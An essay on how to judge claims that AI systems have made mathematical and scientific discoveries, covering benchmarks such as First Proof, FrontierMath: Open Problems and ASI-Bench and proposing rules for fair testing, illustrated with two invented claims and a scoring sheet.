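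First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) sets out the current rules. Each system gets one attempt at each of ten problems, all of which have a human proof of at most 12 pages. About 30 referees grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and give separate marks for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. In October the systems had 24 hours and no human input. Wrong answers lost points, so that leaving a problem blank would score better than submitting a wrong answer.

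GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls Astra and several other models many times, solved nine for $1,888. Each of its two extra solutions cost about $926, compared with about $5 for each of Astra's. But a system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in every answer even though it cost about $2,000 to run. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's.

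In June, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported on the second round. The comparison favours humans, because a problem enters the test only after a mathematician has solved it, with no 24-hour limit. A fairer comparison would be with a mathematician who had never seen the ten problems, and few could solve ten problems from such different fields in a day. The systems, however, benefit from working on problems that certainly have a short solution, and the Navier–Stokes rumour showed that knowing a problem is within reach helps a great deal.

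### Problems that may have no solution

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of 50 problems that working mathematicians proposed and have not solved. An editorial board sorts them into four levels of importance, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. The lowest is "Moderately Interesting", and the highest is "Breakthrough", a result that the median mathematician would want to know about even if it were far from their own field.

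Each problem comes with a verifier written for it, and each model gets four attempts. Each answer must be a concrete object or a procedure, such as a curve with certain properties, so that software can check it. This requirement excludes most of the important questions in mathematics. A verifier also cannot confirm that an object does not exist. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable, and failing those does not show that a model lacks ability.

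Epoch AI removes a problem from its list once somebody solves it, so models do not get percentage scores. The list can still provide a record of how many interesting problems AI has not solved, which Epoch AI calls a "denominator". The test is still unfair in one way, because Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and a developer with a verifier could let its model test many more attempts than a rival could. By September 2026, only OpenAI had bought access.

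Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page also shows how hard it is to assign credit. Until September, Epoch AI marked a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked autonomously. On 11 August it credited humans with solving a problem about the mathematical group M₂₃, although one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. The next day it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half their places. The report of the solution had named three humans as well as Claude. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that humans solved by actively directing an AI and probably could not have solved without it.

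### Taking the instructions away

Another way to measure human help is to vary it deliberately. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *ASI-Bench*, which contains 60 research projects from 11 fields, including chemistry, astronomy, medicine and robotics. An agent works on each project under four sets of instructions, with the same data and scoring. The table gives the average scores of 18 combinations of model and software.

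| What the agent receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The full method, step by step | 50.91 |
| The general method only | 29.10 |
| Only the goal and the data | 26.62 |
| The goal, the data and irrelevant information | 26.99 |

The agents' scores fell by about 22 points when they weren't given the detailed steps, and by only 2.5 more when they also had to choose the method. They were therefore much worse at turning a method into a working procedure than at finding a suitable one. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, scored 51.60 when given only the goal and the data.

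*ASI-Bench* is much broader than the mathematical tests, but this breadth took experts more than 31,000 hours of work, or over 500 for each project that passed their reviews. Its projects have reference results for the scoring programs to use, so a high score would not be a discovery, though it would show that an agent can carry out research.

The AI company Apodex has tried to include real discoveries. In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked through 561 industries, collected 423 valuable problems and chose 20 for a first release. Some concern past events whose outcome the AI does not know, and others will stay open until new evidence decides them.

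Since that evidence may take years, Apodex also grades the investigation itself. A judge reads a log of what the AI did, without knowing which AI it was or whether it succeeded. The judge gives marks for six things: using tools well, repairing errors, considering alternatives, staying consistent, supporting claims with evidence, and recognising the limits of a conclusion. This gives an early result, but the marks may not match the eventual outcome. For example, Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because mould had contaminated one of his dishes, and a judge would have given him few marks for procedure.

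One of the 20 problems is to design the shell of a virus that carries gene therapy into cells. Apodex's system beat the best published results on all four parts of this problem by 7%. Apodex tested its own system on its own benchmark, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. The scores also depend on indirect measures of success, such as laboratory measurements, so a better score may not mean a better treatment.

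### Rules for a fair test

A fair test should use problems and a passing standard chosen in advance. Otherwise a company can try many things and then describe whatever worked as the goal. The problems should also be reasonably independent. Of the 68 conjectures Bloom chose for the Erdős benchmark, seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that one new insight could conceivably settle all seven.

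A fair test has to count every attempt, including failures, because even a system that succeeds 1% of the time will probably produce a success to announce after a few hundred tries. When OpenAI announced its ten proofs in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but the company did not say how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

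*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems for the company's much larger October release, and that OpenAI published results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failures cost as much as successes, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. This is still cheap, but calculating it requires knowing how many problems the model attempted.

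The testers should also record all human help, including who chose the problem and what people typed. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 results. Complete logs would be better than a general statement that the AI worked alone, since people can honestly disagree about which of their contributions mattered.

Independent judges should decide who passed, if possible without knowing who or what produced the work. The International Mathematical Olympiad did this in 2025 when it graded Google's solutions anonymously, as it did the students'. Outside advice is useful but does not replace outside grading. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release its October results, which was a separate matter from choosing which results to release. For a business, the judges are paying customers, and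 an outside accountant should confirm that these customers are real.

A test of general intelligence needs to cover several unrelated fields. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham imagined one hidden benchmark of boring temporary work and another of video games. He said that if a new model improved on both at once, it might have become better at generalising, or its developer might have bought training material that happened to resemble one of them. Testing more fields makes the second explanation less likely.

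Finally, a group of humans should attempt the same problems with the same budget. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether nine solutions out of ten, or a loss of $203 per company, is good. "The same budget" can mean the same money or the same time, and the choice can decide the winner, so a careful report would give both comparisons. The $36 that GPT-6 Astra used in October would pay a mathematician for less than an hour. Given months and a salary, the same mathematician might well solve a problem that Astra could not.

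### Scoring two invented claims

Suppose a company announces that its AI has discovered antibiotics. The company had published a list of 40 dangerous bacteria beforehand. It reports that the AI found drugs that cure mice infected with three of them and failed for the other 37. Its chemists chose which of the AI's many suggested compounds to make but kept no record of their reasons. An outside laboratory repeated the successful experiments. For comparison, the company cites an older project in which human chemists had a much larger budget.

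A second company announces that its AI turned $5,000 into $50,000 in a year by running an online shop. The company had registered this target in advance. The AI ran 20 online shops, each starting with $5,000, and the company reports only the best one. The shops sold several unrelated kinds of product. The company publishes every message its staff sent to the AI, and its own accountants checked the profit. It also gave 20 human founders $5,000 and a year each, and three of them reached $50,000.

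The scoring sheet gives 2 points if a claim follows a rule, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it does not.

| Rule | Antibiotics | Online shops |
|---|---|---|
| Problems fixed in advance | 2 | 2 |
| Every attempt counted | 2 | 0 |
| Human help recorded | 0 | 2 |
| Independent judging | 2 | 1 |
| Several unrelated fields | 0 | 1 |
| Human group with the same budget | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

The shops are the weaker evidence, despite their higher total. If all 20 shops had simply gambled at fair odds, up to two could be expected to multiply their money by ten, so one success may be luck. If the other 19 shops all missed the target, the AI's success rate was 5%, compared with 15% for the human founders. The company's human comparison is excellent, but it can't be used until the company publishes the missing results.

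The antibiotics are real, and the outside laboratory makes a mistake unlikely, but it is unclear whether the AI or the chemists discovered them. If the AI suggested 1,000 compounds for each of the bacteria and the chemists recognised the right one, much of the skill was theirs. The company could settle this by repeating the search with a fixed rule for choosing compounds, such as making the AI's top five. Even then, the result would concern only one field and would be weak evidence of general intelligence.

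A zero on this sheet can therefore matter more than the total, and which zero matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether an AI is generally intelligent should care that it works in only one field and that it had help from chemists, but a hospital that wants new antibiotics has no reason to care about either.

### Changing the test after an AI passes it

People who believe in rapid AI progress often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, or making a test harder after a machine has passed it. Some of these changes are harmless. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. By mid-2025 models were winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was settled. To keep comparing models, researchers had to find harder problems.

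Someone who said that passing a test would prove general intelligence can fairly withdraw the test if they can show how a machine passed it without being general. For example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could do nothing but play chess. People who had thought that chess required general intelligence learned that it did not.

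Winograd schemas are a harder case. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a machine must work out what "it" refers to. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham recalled that a good score on them was once one of five conditions for recognising AGI. LLMs now get nearly all of them right. Adamczewski thought that AI would have had little effect on the world if it had stopped improving at that point. Burnham replied that the scores were a real sign that people could at last talk to computers. If so, the test detected something important, but it was a mistake to call it AGI.

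An observer who withdraws a test after an AI passes it is in effect raising their estimate of how likely a narrow system was to pass. That is reasonable if somebody has found a narrow method that works, but if the only new fact is that an AI passed, the observer is letting their conclusion about the AI decide what counts as evidence.

Even people who try to be fair sometimes revise a test after seeing the results. Epoch AI rates its open problems cautiously because it would be "disappointing to downgrade a problem's notability after it was solved". In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro became the first AI to solve one of them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting it to do so. In July, Epoch AI removed a problem about hypergraphs, apparently the same one, because in hindsight it was not notable enough. That judgement may well be correct,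 and anyone can use the public record to question it. But reviewing only solved problems would make AI's record seem worse than it is, so Epoch AI should apply the same scrutiny to unsolved ones. It did remove at least one other problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough solution existed, which is a reason unrelated to success.

The best protection is to write down the conditions beforehand, as Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did at the end of 2024. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of LLMs, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks and agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. Seven of the tasks are things that many competent people or trained specialists can do:

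- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without imaginary cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make paradigm-shifting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs eight tasks to win, so at least one of these three must be among them.

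The bet was still open in December 2026, with a little over a year to run. AI had made a lot of progress on the task about proofs, as the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof showed. But the task covers "arbitrary" proofs, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model can fail to formalise a correct argument when Lean's library lacks the standard results that the argument relies on.

The written conditions still leave room for dispute. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges may have to decide whether a proof can count as a Nobel-calibre discovery. They would also have to decide whether it shifted a paradigm, and how much help is "little". Alpöge's guidance probably disqualifies the Riemann proof. The unit distance proof needed far less help, but hardly anyone would call it a new paradigm.
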